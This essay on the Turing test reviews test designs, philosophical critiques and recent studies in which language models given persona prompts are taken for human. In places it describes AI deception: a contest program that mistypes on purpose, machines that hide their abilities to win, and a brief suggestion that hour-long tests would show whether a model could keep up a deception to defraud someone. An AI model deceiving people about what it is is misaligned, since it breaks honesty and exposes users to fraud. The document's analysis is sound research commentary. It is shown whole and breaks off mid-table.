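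| Version | Length | Judges | Human witnesses | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | 14 minutes per terminal, fixed topics | 10 members of the public | 4, alongside 6 programs | Most human-like program wins | Held |
| Loebner Prize, third contest | 10 minutes plus 8 per terminal, fixed topics | 8 journalists | Some of the 8 terminals | Most human-like program wins | Held |
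| Loebner silver medal, 2010–2018 | 25 minutes per pair | Usually 4, mixed backgrounds | 4, alongside 4 programs | Fool half the judges | Never won; contest defunct |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per witness | 3, no expertise required | 3, alongside 1 computer | Fool 2 of 3 judges and rank level with or above 2 of 3 humans | Open until the end of 2029 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | As for Loebner silver | As for Loebner silver | As for Loebner silver | Pass reliably, plus three other tasks | Median September 2027 |
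| Metaculus, general AI | 2 hours, with images and audio | Told to expose the machine | Number not fixed | One good demonstration, plus three other tasks | Median November 2030 |
| Metaculus, long and informed | At least 2 hours | Experts in how AI fails | Experts in how AI fails | Half the judges rate it above 20 per cent of humans | Median May 2029, as of October 2025 |
| Samotsvety | – | Trying to expose the machine | Top 5 per cent, with access to experts | Pass an adversarial test | Used for forecasts in 2023 |
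| Feigenbaum test | – | Need to know the field | An expert in the field | Pass for an expert | Proposed in 2003 |
| Enhanced test | 5 minutes, two windows | Paid online workers | 1 per game | Judges no better than chance | Run in 2025; the model failed |
| Ten-minute expert chat | 10 minutes | Experts of some kind | – | – | No recognised author |

The silver medal is an awkward standard for Metaculus to borrow because nobody awards it any more. Metaculus resolved its separate question about when the medal would be won, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

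### A ten-minute test written out in full

Anyone running a ten-minute test with expert judges would have to make all the decisions in the table below. The middle column gives one workable set of choices, and the last column shows which decisions the phrase "a ten-minute text chat with expert judges" already settles.

| Decision | One workable choice | Already settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text only | Yes |
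| Time | 10 minutes per witness, so 20 minutes per game | Partly: the 10 minutes could cover both witnesses |
| Judges | 50 people whose job is to find faults in language models | Partly: "expert" could mean expert in chemistry |
| Witnesses per game | One human and one machine, in two windows at once | No |
| Number of games | 4 per judge, 200 in all, never with the same human twice | No |
| Questions | Anything that a witness can answer in text, with the aim of exposing the machine | No |
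| Human witness | A fluent, educated adult who is a stranger to the judge, knows how models fail and tells the truth | No |
| Machine | One fixed version with a published persona prompt and no human help; it may invent a life story | No |
| Outside help | No search engines or other programs for either witness | No |
| Typing speed | Software slows the machine's replies to a human pace | No |
| Rewards | A bonus for the judge and the human when the judge is right | No |
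| Check on the judges | One extra game each against ELIZA; the trial is void unless 45 of the 50 judges catch it | No |
| Pass mark | Judges pick out the human in no more than 108 of the 200 games | No |
| Organisers | People with no stake in the result, who publish every transcript | No |

Many of these choices come from older tests. *Human-Computer Conversation* explains, for example, that the Loebner Prize had rules about typing speed because a program that types too fast is easy to recognize. The bonus comes from the enhanced test, and the well-informed human witness comes from Metaculus. The judges are specialists in how AI fails because their task is to identify the machine.

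The pass mark of 108 is meant to be fair to a good imitator without letting a poor one through. The machine would pass about 88 per cent of the time if judges could only guess, but only about 5 per cent of the time if they could pick out the human in 60 per cent of games. These figures depend on the games being independent, which isn't quite right, since a judge who discovers a good question will use it again.

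Someone who wanted an easier test could change the details in the table and still describe the test in the same words. The two witnesses could share the ten minutes, the experts could be historians who have never tested a language model, and the pass mark could be Turing's 30 per cent. A machine that judges correctly identified in 68 per cent of games would pass that version but almost certainly fail the one in the table.

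The stricter version also makes up for some of what a short test loses. The machine described earlier slips on one question in a hundred. If the judge notices every slip, the human witness never makes one, and the judge guesses when the machine makes none, the judge will be right in about 59 per cent of games. Over 200 games, the machine would then pass only about 8 per cent of the time, much the same as its chance of surviving a single two-hour interview. Many short conversations can therefore replace a long one when the machine's faults are scattered at random. They can't reveal faults that appear only after an hour, and the possibility of such faults is the strongest reason to insist on longer tests.

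## The case that no conversation can define human-level intelligence

Some critics think that no conversation can show whether a machine has human-level intelligence, not even a two-hour test with expert judges, which is harder to pass than a ten-minute chat. A machine might talk sensibly for as long as the judges liked without being intelligent, or an intelligent machine might fail because it had never lived a human life. More recent critics tend to say that people are too easy to fool.

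### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block set out to show that something could converse as sensibly as a person and have no intelligence at all. He first made the conversational definition of intelligence as strong as he could. He removed human judges from the definition because a program like ELIZA can fool them, and because they may reject an intelligent machine whose style seems mechanical. He also dropped the idea of passing a single test, since one pass might be a fluke, and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might say.

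He then described a machine with this capacity. Two people can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say at each turn. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and types the fourth.

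This machine would always have a reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of how well he plays chess.

A longer test would not help, because the programmers could prepare two-hour conversations instead. Keeping the length secret would not help either, as long as there was some upper limit. Block points out that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

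Block concludes that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, though it doesn't have to work like a human brain. If we had traded with Martians and enjoyed their films for years, and then found that their minds worked very differently from ours, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent after all. He rules out only certain ways of producing answers, such as looking them up. He admits that he can't say much about what the acceptable ways have in common, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing.

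### Why nobody could build it

Block roughly estimates that the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour. He argues that this length doesn't matter, because one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, whether or not anyone could build it.

Shieber accepts the objection that a machine could pass a conversational test by reciting memorised answers. In a blog post, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), he calls it the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. But he also asks how long a test such a machine could pass if it had the whole universe for its memory.

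The number of replies the machine must store depends on how many different things a judge might type. English is quite predictable, and Shieber uses an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon that each character carries about one bit of information. A message of 60 characters then has about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, likely versions. If a judge sends only seven such messages in a ten-minute chat, they carry 420 bits, which gives about 3 × 10¹²⁶ possible conversations. The machine needs a stored reply for each of them, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

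Shieber's own limits allow the machine more memory, because they don't assume that storing a bit takes an atom. His first estimate assumes one bit in every region of the smallest size that physics allows, which gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits for the universe, and he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. More recent physics suggests that the information in a region depends on its surface area rather than its volume, which lowers the figure to about 10¹²⁰. The table shows how much a judge could type before each memory ran out if each stored reply took a single bit, though real replies would need more.

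| Memory | Capacity in bits | Characters from the judge | Messages of 60 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball one mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10²⁸ | 94 | 1.6 |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 266 | 4.4 |
| The universe, limited by its surface area | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 6.6 |
| The universe, with one bit in every smallest possible region | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 | 11 |

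There are therefore slightly too many possible seven-message conversations to store in a universe whose capacity is limited by its surface area, though they would fit within Shieber's 10²⁰⁰ bits. At two questions a minute, a ten-minute test would allow twenty messages and about 10³⁶¹ possible conversations, too many to store on any of these estimates.

Shieber says that less than a minute of conversation is enough, but he assumes speech at 200 words a minute. A judge who types 40 words a minute would need more than three minutes to produce the same number of words, plus time to read the replies. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) shortens his estimate from about 37 seconds to 27 by including the time a signal needs to cross such a large memory. Beyond a certain size, extra storage is useless because the machine can't fetch the answer in time. The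 one-mile-radius ball in the table also comes from this paper, and it would last less than six seconds.

Proudfoot reports Copeland's view that Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast suggest a similar reply to machines like Block's, based on the practical limits of storage.

### What the calculation leaves open

A machine that passes an unrestricted test of this length cannot be looking up whole conversations in a complete list, but it could be using an incomplete list that happens to cover what the judges ask.

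Shieber deals with this possibility by treating the judges' questions as a random sample. Suppose a machine can cope with no more than half of all possible lines of questioning, and judges try *k* of them at random. The chance that it copes with more than three-quarters of the sample is less than e to the power −*k*/16. This limit is about 1 in 500 when *k* is 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ when *k* is 1,000, so judges would almost certainly catch a machine with large gaps in its list.

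But real judges don't choose their questions at random. Suppose that nearly everything they type is one of 10,000 stock remarks, such as asking where the witness lives. Seven turns would still allow 10²⁸ conversations, but a program that answers each remark separately needs only 10,000 replies. It would also need a few ways of changing the subject whenever a judge referred back to something said earlier, since otherwise it would give itself away. Block suggested a hybrid of this kind, with a small number of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He added that the program would not have to be perfect, because people taking a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble.

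Shieber agrees that predictable questions invalidate the proof. His example is a "cooked demo", in which someone asks a program only what it can handle. The transcript may look just as impressive as a genuine one, and a reader cannot tell whether the judge chose the questions freely. Publishing the transcripts of a test is still worthwhile, but readers also have to trust whoever ran it.

Even the largest of today's language models is tiny compared with the table Block imagined, so it must compose replies to conversations that nobody has had before, and no programmer thought of its puns. Block's reason for saying his machine isn't intelligent therefore doesn't apply to these models. This doesn't show that they are intelligent, and Shieber says that he has defeated only one argument against the test and that others may succeed.

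Block himself also imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It needs no lookup table and could converse for a decade as easily as for an hour, but he still thinks it would not be intelligent. Many people will find this harder to accept than his verdict on the lookup table, because the computer works out each answer instead of retrieving one that a programmer supplied. Block made a similar, more cautious suggestion about a robot that simulates your psychology, but told Shieber in 2002 that that suggestion went too far.

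Block is right that a capacity for conversation can't define intelligence. But his hypothetical lookup table gives us little reason to dismiss a real machine's pass, as long as the judges asked questions nobody could have predicted.

### The Seagull Test

Block worried that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, thought that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but worried that other intelligent machines would fail. He argued that the test can guarantee only "culturally-oriented human intelligence".

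He tells a story about two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't agree on what flying is, since a thrown pebble moves through the air and a penguin has wings and feathers. They decide to certify that a machine can fly only if no experiment lets them tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and possibly seagulls from other islands.

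French thought a judge could use what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal unconscious associations, to expose any machine that hadn't lived as we have. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The judge could measure this effect in a group of people before the test, then give both witnesses the same task and see whose timings were closer to the group's.

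If that seems unfair, the judge could instead ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected most people to dislike the cereal name, because it suggests words like "ugh" and "blob", and to find the teddy bear's name rather sweet, because it is close to "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge would put fifty to a hundred such questions to a group of people beforehand, then pick as the human the witness whose answers were closer to the group's average. The questions could also use ordinary words, such as asking how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People might rate them four out of ten, but only someone who knows what children do in autumn would think of leaves as a hiding place at all.

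French argued that a tester can't ban these questions because they can't be separated from other questions. Rating a joke or a line of poetry also draws on a lifetime of associations. For the same reason, he thought any attempt to "fix" the test to measure intelligence in general would fail.

He also thought that a machine would need to have experienced the world much as we do to answer correctly. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could get human-like answers from the statistics of a large collection of text. Critics objected that his simple program couldn't handle even easy examples. Turney's idea looks much stronger now that language models learn from far more text. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which has no body, as the human in 73 per cent of games.

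That result shows that a machine doesn't need a human childhood to pass the tests people actually run. It doesn't quite refute French, because his method requires judges to survey a group of people in advance and compare the answers, whereas these judges made small talk for five minutes. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (French, 2000), he even claimed that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass the standard test, which now seems true only when judges use methods like his.

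French agrees that a machine that passes the test is intelligent, so his objection matters more when a machine fails and people conclude that it isn't human-level. A machine might do a chemist's work as well as any chemist and still fail because it likes the name Flugblogs. French also complained that the test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although dogs seem to have more of it than sparrows and less than eight-year-old children. A developer whose machine fails can't tell from the result whether it is closest to a sparrow, a dog or a child.

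### Imitation as a goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test was a badly designed experiment and an even worse goal, and they wanted their field to abandon it. They described Turing as limiting each conversation to "say, 10 minutes", although he wrote five. This is an early appearance of the ten-minute figure, but they were summarising Turing's game and did not propose a test of their own.

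They object to the design because a machine passes when judges fail to find a difference. Psychology students learn early not to plan an experiment around finding nothing, because someone can always object that a closer look might have found something. A pass may mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge's questions weren't revealing enough. To decide which, we need to know which questions are revealing, and the test was supposed to let us avoid arguing about that.

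Hayes and Ford go too far when they add that the test "can test only for complete success". A win rate can rise from 20 to 35 to 50 per cent as machines improve, and experimenters can compare it with ELIZA's. But a win rate measures success against a particular set of judges, and we can't infer from it how the machine would have done against a better judge, so their point about looking harder still stands.

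Critics also say that the test is circular. If it measures "human conversational competence", and we can explain that competence only as the ability to pass the test, then we learn nothing new from a pass. A defender can avoid the circle by naming other things that a machine with this competence should be able to do, such as follow an unfamiliar argument or notice a contradiction, but these have to be checked separately.

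Hayes and Ford's objection to imitation as a goal is more persuasive. To win, a machine must hide any talent that humans lack and constantly manage the impression it makes. One program that won the Loebner Prize deliberately mistyped words and corrected them at human speed. Hayes and Ford said that pursuing imitation would produce "an artificial con artist", and compared it to gluing a beak and feathers on an aeroplane. People spent centuries trying to build machines that flew like birds, which was sensible while nobody knew how flight worked, but they made faster progress once they stopped.

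They thought that the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike us, and that a human-like one would be nearly useless. The second claim looks weak now that many people pay to talk to programs that converse much as a person would. Even so, an assistant that made deliberate spelling mistakes or pretended to be bad at arithmetic would annoy most users. Developers have good reason not to aim at passing the test, since it rewards some behaviour that nobody wants, but that leaves open what we should conclude when a machine passes anyway.

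### Too easy to fool

Critics of the recent results mostly object that the judges are gullible. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, written after GPT-4.5's success, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". He says that Eugene Goostman, the supposed winner in 2014, contributed nothing of lasting value to AI. He also doubts that a machine able to fool many people for a few minutes could fool a trained judge for hours, though he says he wouldn't care much even if it could.

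Many of the speakers at a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2025, held to mark 75 years since Turing's paper, agreed that the test had outlived its usefulness, according to Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing overestimated human intelligence, because "it's incredibly easy to fool people". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled how shocked Joseph Weizenbaum had been by the delusions that brief contact with ELIZA could produce in normal people. Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, said more cautiously that the ease of deceiving people "somewhat" undermines the test.

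Millican's wording seems about right. If people are easy to fool, passing a test with ordinary judges means less. But this is an argument for better judges, and someone who favours a long test run by experts would agree with it. To show that no conversation is enough, a critic has to explain what would be missing even if the judges were hard to fool.

Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that language models make the test irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines", and that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of the intellectual operations of a human. Like Block, she appeals to how the answers are produced. But in Block's example, programmers had thought of every reply in advance, and nobody has done this for a language model. Calling a model a prediction machine doesn't tell us how much it understands, because predicting what comes next in an unfamiliar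 conversation might take very little understanding or a great deal.

The complaint persists in the popular press. *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose*, published in The Skeptic in September 2026, asked why people still treat the test as "some sort of magical talisman" after decades of research on computers, brains and intelligence.

### What the critics would use instead

Marcus would replace the test with what he calls the comprehension challenge, which he first proposed in 2014. A machine and human viewers would watch a television programme that was new to them and answer questions about it. The machine might have to explain, while watching four seasons of *Succession*, who was lying to whom and why. It would not have to pretend to be anyone, and its answers could be compared with those of the human viewers.

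The challenge would also be expensive, and Marcus estimates that it would cost $25 million to $50 million. Viewers post analyses online within hours of a popular programme, so the organisers would have to keep writing new questions and prevent the machine from looking up the answers. Nobody had run the challenge in full when Marcus wrote, and he was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. A perfect score would show only that a machine understands television as well as people do. Marcus would still need an argument like Dennett's to conclude that the machine has general intelligence.

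The philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) offers a more detailed alternative in *Intelligence is not deception*. He accepts judging intelligence by behaviour, but sees no reason why the relevant behaviour should be fooling a questioner. In his "community-based intelligence test", an AI system joins an existing group of people who interact regularly on some platform and don't know they are taking part in a test. The system passes if they still can't identify it as a computer after enough interactions. Ideally, its developers should have aimed to give it human-like intelligence, without having the test in mind.

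Testing a machine within a group over time has clear advantages over a short chat. Members of a group return to old subjects, remember what people said last month and ask each other for help, so a machine would need more than small talk to pass. Pantsar also thinks that experts in a field are the best judges of intelligence in that field, which suggests running the test in a group of chemists or mathematicians.

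But the machine still passes by being mistaken for a human. French could object that this is still a Seagull Test, which only something that flies like a seagull can pass, and Hayes and Ford that it still penalises a machine for being better than us. People who don't suspect anything are also less likely to ask probing questions, which is why defenders of Turing's game dismiss the people ELIZA fooled. Someone also has to decide how many interactions are enough, just as someone had to choose ten minutes.

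The other common approach is to list the abilities that make up intelligence and test each one. French suggested testing whether a system can form categories, learn new concepts and adapt old ones to a new setting. The Metaculus definition of general AI is a more practical list. It includes a two-hour conversation and also the assembly of a model car, which a machine can do without hiding its abilities.

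Such lists are arbitrary too. Nothing about intelligence makes building a model car a better test than cooking a meal, and a different committee would have chosen different tasks. The committee also has to decide how to combine the results. If a system must pass every task, one badly chosen task can fail a machine that excels at all the others. If it needs only a high average, a system that programs brilliantly might pass despite being unable to learn anything new. Pantsar quotes the psychologist Charles Spearman, who complained in 1927 that "intelligence" had so many meanings that it finally had none. A list only fixes one of those meanings for the test.

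A list at least makes these choices visible. Two people who disagree about the model car can judge the separate results for themselves, whereas a judge's verdict of "human" combines them all. But developers can prepare for a published list, as Dennett's small town could prepare for its visitor, which is why Marcus wants fresh questions. Letting a judge ask anything is still one of the easiest ways to test a machine on questions its developers did not prepare for, so someone who rejects conversation as a definition may still want to include one in the test.

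## Do judges do better with more time?

So far there is only weak evidence that judges catch more machines as a conversation goes on. Anyone who would dismiss a five-minute pass but accept a two-hour one must expect that they do. Ordinary judges given fifteen minutes instead of five still couldn't tell two good language models from humans, although they may have mistaken the models for humans less often.

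### The five-minute games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports three studies, with predictions registered in advance for each. Games in the first two lasted up to five minutes, and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate comes from those games. The participants in the first study were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. Jones and Bergen then repeated the study with 158 people, with an average age of 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

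Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had two chat windows side by side, one for another participant and one for a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their minds, judges said which witness was human, how sure they were and why. They did not find out after each round whether they had been right.

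Each judge played four games. In two of them, the judge faced GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, each with a persona prompt telling it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In another, the judge faced one of the same models without the persona prompt, and in the last, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona. Without the persona prompt, no language model won more than 38 per cent of its games.

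Across the 1,023 games in these two studies, LLaMa with its persona won 56 per cent of the time, well behind GPT-4.5 but far ahead of ELIZA, which won 23 per cent. The table splits these win rates by group and adds the results of the later, longer study.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | – |
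| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

Students did better than online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with the human witness, a fellow student they could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

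In the five-minute tests, the median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so a typical judge sent each witness only about four messages.

### Tripling the time

Jones and Bergen ran the third study to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who each played two games as judge and two as witness. This time judges could not finish early, so every game lasted the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

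Judges picked out the human in 83 per cent of games against ELIZA, but in only 44 per cent against LLaMa and 41 per cent against GPT-5. Jones and Bergen conclude that the original passes did not depend on rushing the judges.

LLaMa and ELIZA, the only two machines that the same kind of judge faced at both lengths, won less often in the longer games. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell by nine points, from 64.7 to 55.6 per cent, and ELIZA's by nearly eleven, from 27.4 to 16.8 per cent. LLaMa's overall win rate was 56 per cent at both lengths, but the five-minute figure also includes students, who took no part in the longer study. The drop from GPT-4.5's 75.5 per cent to GPT-5's 59.3 per cent is larger, but that may be because GPT-5 is a worse imitator.

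Neither like-for-like fall is statistically significant on its own. LLaMa's results are compatible with anything from a true fall of 20 points to a rise of two. Experimenters would need about 450 games at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point fall, and these studies had 139 and 151.

The two falls are stronger evidence together than separately. If time made no difference, a combined change this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This figure is rough because it treats every game as independent, although each person judged several. Besides having more time, the judges in the longer study played fewer games, could not stop early and took part later, when they may have known more about chatbots. More time probably helped a little, but this comparison is not enough to rely on by itself.

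Even if the improvement is real, it may not continue with longer conversations. With five minutes, online workers were right only 35 per cent of the time, because something about LLaMa seemed more human to them than the human did. With fifteen minutes they were right 44 per cent of the time, which is still worse than guessing. They may have been slowly learning to recognise the machine, in which case their accuracy would have passed 50 per cent with more time. But the longer conversation may only have weakened a misleading first impression, in which case their accuracy would level off at 50 per cent however long they talked.

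### Messages rather than minutes

Jones and Bergen also checked whether judges were more accurate in longer games within each study. In the five-minute studies, judges who took longer were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Judges were right more often in longer games against LLaMa (p = 0.0125), but less often in longer games against ELIZA (p = 0.038).

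These comparisons are hard to interpret because judges chose when to stop. A judge who recognises ELIZA after one reply has no reason to continue, so long games against ELIZA would tend to come from judges who were unsure. The LLaMa result is harder to explain this way and suggests that time helps. But it is one of several comparisons, and when Jones and Bergen counted messages instead of minutes, none of the links was statistically significant.

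A commenter on an online forum reanalysed the data and drew a much stronger conclusion, that the best model passed mainly because five minutes is too short for a human to type very much. According to the commenter, human witnesses start to beat the model once they have sent seven or eight replies, and the number of turns predicts their success better than anything else. The model replied about three times as fast as people did, and a significant share of its wins came against people who said little or nothing.

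This was an informal analysis in a forum comment, and the fifteen-minute study counts against it. Human witnesses in that study typically sent about eleven replies, well past the supposed turning point, but still lost to GPT-5 in 59 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen also found no sign that judges did better in games with more messages (p was above 0.5 for every machine). The forum analysis concerned GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5, but the same thing happened with LLaMa, which was in both studies.

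The pattern in the five-minute games may be real but have little to do with time. The median conversation had only eight messages, counting both sides, so a witness who sent seven or eight replies was unusually quick or keen. Such people may be more convincing than others however long the game lasts. If so, a judge would benefit more from a livelier human witness than from ten more minutes with a dull one.

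The commenter's criticism of the trial over silent witnesses is fair, whatever effect time has. A longer game gives witnesses who type slowly more chances to reply, but it doesn't make bored witnesses try harder.

### Long games with few questions

A long test can also contain little conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, September 2026) describes a three-party test in Finnish with no time limit. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant judged one game while acting as a witness in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The American judges asked each witness about as many in five minutes.

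At the end of Segersven and Henttonen's games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were unsure. The researchers had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. The software had instructed the model to make each answer about as long as the human's, which removed one possible clue.

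Their judges had mostly made up their minds by the end but were hardly more accurate. They also gave a provisional verdict after every pair of answers, and were unsure in 24 per cent of these but in only 8 per cent of the final verdicts. Leaving out the unsure ones, 49 per cent of the provisional verdicts were right, compared with 52 per cent of the final ones.

Judges relied mainly on how an answer fitted with earlier ones in only 9 of the 178 exchanges, and doing so did not help them. A long conversation is supposed to allow this kind of comparison, but with five questions each, they had few earlier answers to go back to.

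The clearest sign that length can matter comes from an older study that measured dialogues in turns rather than minutes. *X-TURING* (2024) reports that GPT-4's average pass rate peaked at 51.9 per cent in three-turn dialogues, and that pass rates generally fell significantly as the dialogues grew longer. The longest version had 110 turns, but software generated the first hundred, and the person and the machine conversed live only for the last ten. The judge therefore had a long record to examine but had not chosen most of the questions.

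Messages also became wordier as the dialogues went on, which may have helped judges identify the machine. If so, this is an example of a fault that a five-minute test would miss. It might be easy to correct by telling the model to keep its messages short, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### When less than a minute is enough

Judges need far less time when the conversation is spoken. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people to listen to recorded conversations and say whether one of the speakers was human. Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversations typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and 397 people gave 2,968 verdicts.

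No system passed. Listeners judged the machines to be human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Most listeners identified the machines within a minute, even though they couldn't ask anything and so had less control than any judge in Turing's game.

The systems scored close to human level on memory and logic, at least within such short conversations. Judges could tell they were machines mainly from their regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and lack of hesitations and breathing sounds. A text chat removes all of these vocal clues and leaves judges with far less evidence per minute. Li and colleagues collected the verdicts by September 2025, so newer systems may sound more natural. Their results still show that a short test can be hard to pass if judges have enough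 evidence.

### Changing the machine instead of the clock

In text, better models have made much more difference than longer games. In an earlier two-party trial, Jones and Bergen found that judges called GPT-3.5 human 20 per cent of the time, GPT-4 with the most successful prompt 49.7 per cent, and real people 66 per cent. In the 2026 paper, they note that GPT-4 reached 54 per cent in the next trial and that its successor, GPT-4o, later reached 77 per cent. They also cite earlier three-party trials in which judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

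*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) found a similar change between models. The study collected 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and colour estimation. Most judges only saw finished responses, but judges in one live test questioned both a human and a machine, as in Turing's game. They could always tell GPT-3.5-Turbo from the human, but could not always do so with LLaMA-3-70B when its safeguards were disabled.

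Moving from one model to the next has therefore changed scores by tens of points, while tripling the time may have changed them by about ten. These comparisons are inexact because the prompts and judges also changed. But a time limit that was long enough to expose the models of 2023 may be much too short for later ones. Judges needed only a few minutes to recognise GPT-3.5, so anyone who chose a standard of five or ten minutes then would have based it on machines that were easy to identify.

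### "No better than chance"

Experimenters usually declare a pass when judges do not perform significantly better than chance. People then tend to report that the machine is indistinguishable from a human, which is a much stronger claim. Hayes and Ford's warning about experiments that find no difference applies here, because a trial can be too small to detect a real one.

The Finnish test was too small to show whether judges do better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The judges gave 17 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones, which meets that condition but is also compatible with any true accuracy from about 35 to 68 per cent. The model might therefore fool judges in most games or be caught in about two out of three.

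The judges gave a definite verdict in 33 games and would have had to be right in at least 23 of them to count as significantly better than chance. If such judges can really identify the machine 65 per cent of the time, they would reach 23 only about 36 per cent of the time. The machine would therefore pass nearly two trials in three, even though most judges could spot it. Under this rule, a developer could make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer judges.

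To show that two things are practically the same, a tester has to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the real difference is smaller. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. For example, a tester might decide that judges can't tell the machine from a human if their true accuracy lies between 45 and 55 per cent. The tester would need about 860 games to have a four-in-five chance of showing this, even if the machine were a perfect imitator. With a range of 40 to 60 per cent, about 215 games would be enough.

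Often, though, we only want to know whether judges do better than chance, because a machine has clearly not been caught if judges mistake it for the human most of the time. On this question, the fifteen-minute study is much more informative than the Finnish one. Its judges' results are consistent with a true accuracy of 37 to 52 per cent against LLaMa and 33 to 49 per cent against GPT-5, so judges like these are unlikely to identify either machine much more than half the time. The students' five-minute games against LLaMa are less conclusive. The students picked out the human in 55 per cent of games, which counts as a pass for LLaMa but is consistent with a true accuracy as high as 64 per cent.

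Jones and Bergen use ELIZA to answer the objection that judges may have been guessing. The answer is good, because inattentive judges would not have caught ELIZA 83 per cent of the time. But ELIZA's failings are so obvious that catching it doesn't show the judges would notice a subtle difference. A machine between ELIZA and GPT-5 would be a better check, and experimenters could make one by giving a good model a deliberate fault, such as forgetting whatever the judge said more than five messages ago.

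Machines can also differ from humans in ways that people don't notice. Zhang and colleagues found that simple computer programs were better than human judges at telling AI responses from human ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the programs, which had learned from labelled examples, while most of the people had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave a program only as many examples as people had seen, people did better on one visual task and the program did better on two others. Still, the responses must differ for the programs to tell them apart, so calling a machine "indistinguishable" from a human only means that certain judges can't tell the difference.

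### What an hour would add

Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding. Such tests would also show how well a model could keep up a long deception, such as winning someone's trust to defraud them.

In the trials, judges sent each witness four messages in a typical five-minute game and eleven in a fifteen-minute game. At the fifteen-minute pace, they would send about 44 in an hour. The table shows how often judges would be right if, as in the earlier calculations, they noticed every slip and otherwise guessed.

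| How often the machine slips | 4 questions (5 minutes) | 11 questions (15 minutes) | 44 questions (1 hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 100 | 52% | 55% | 68% |
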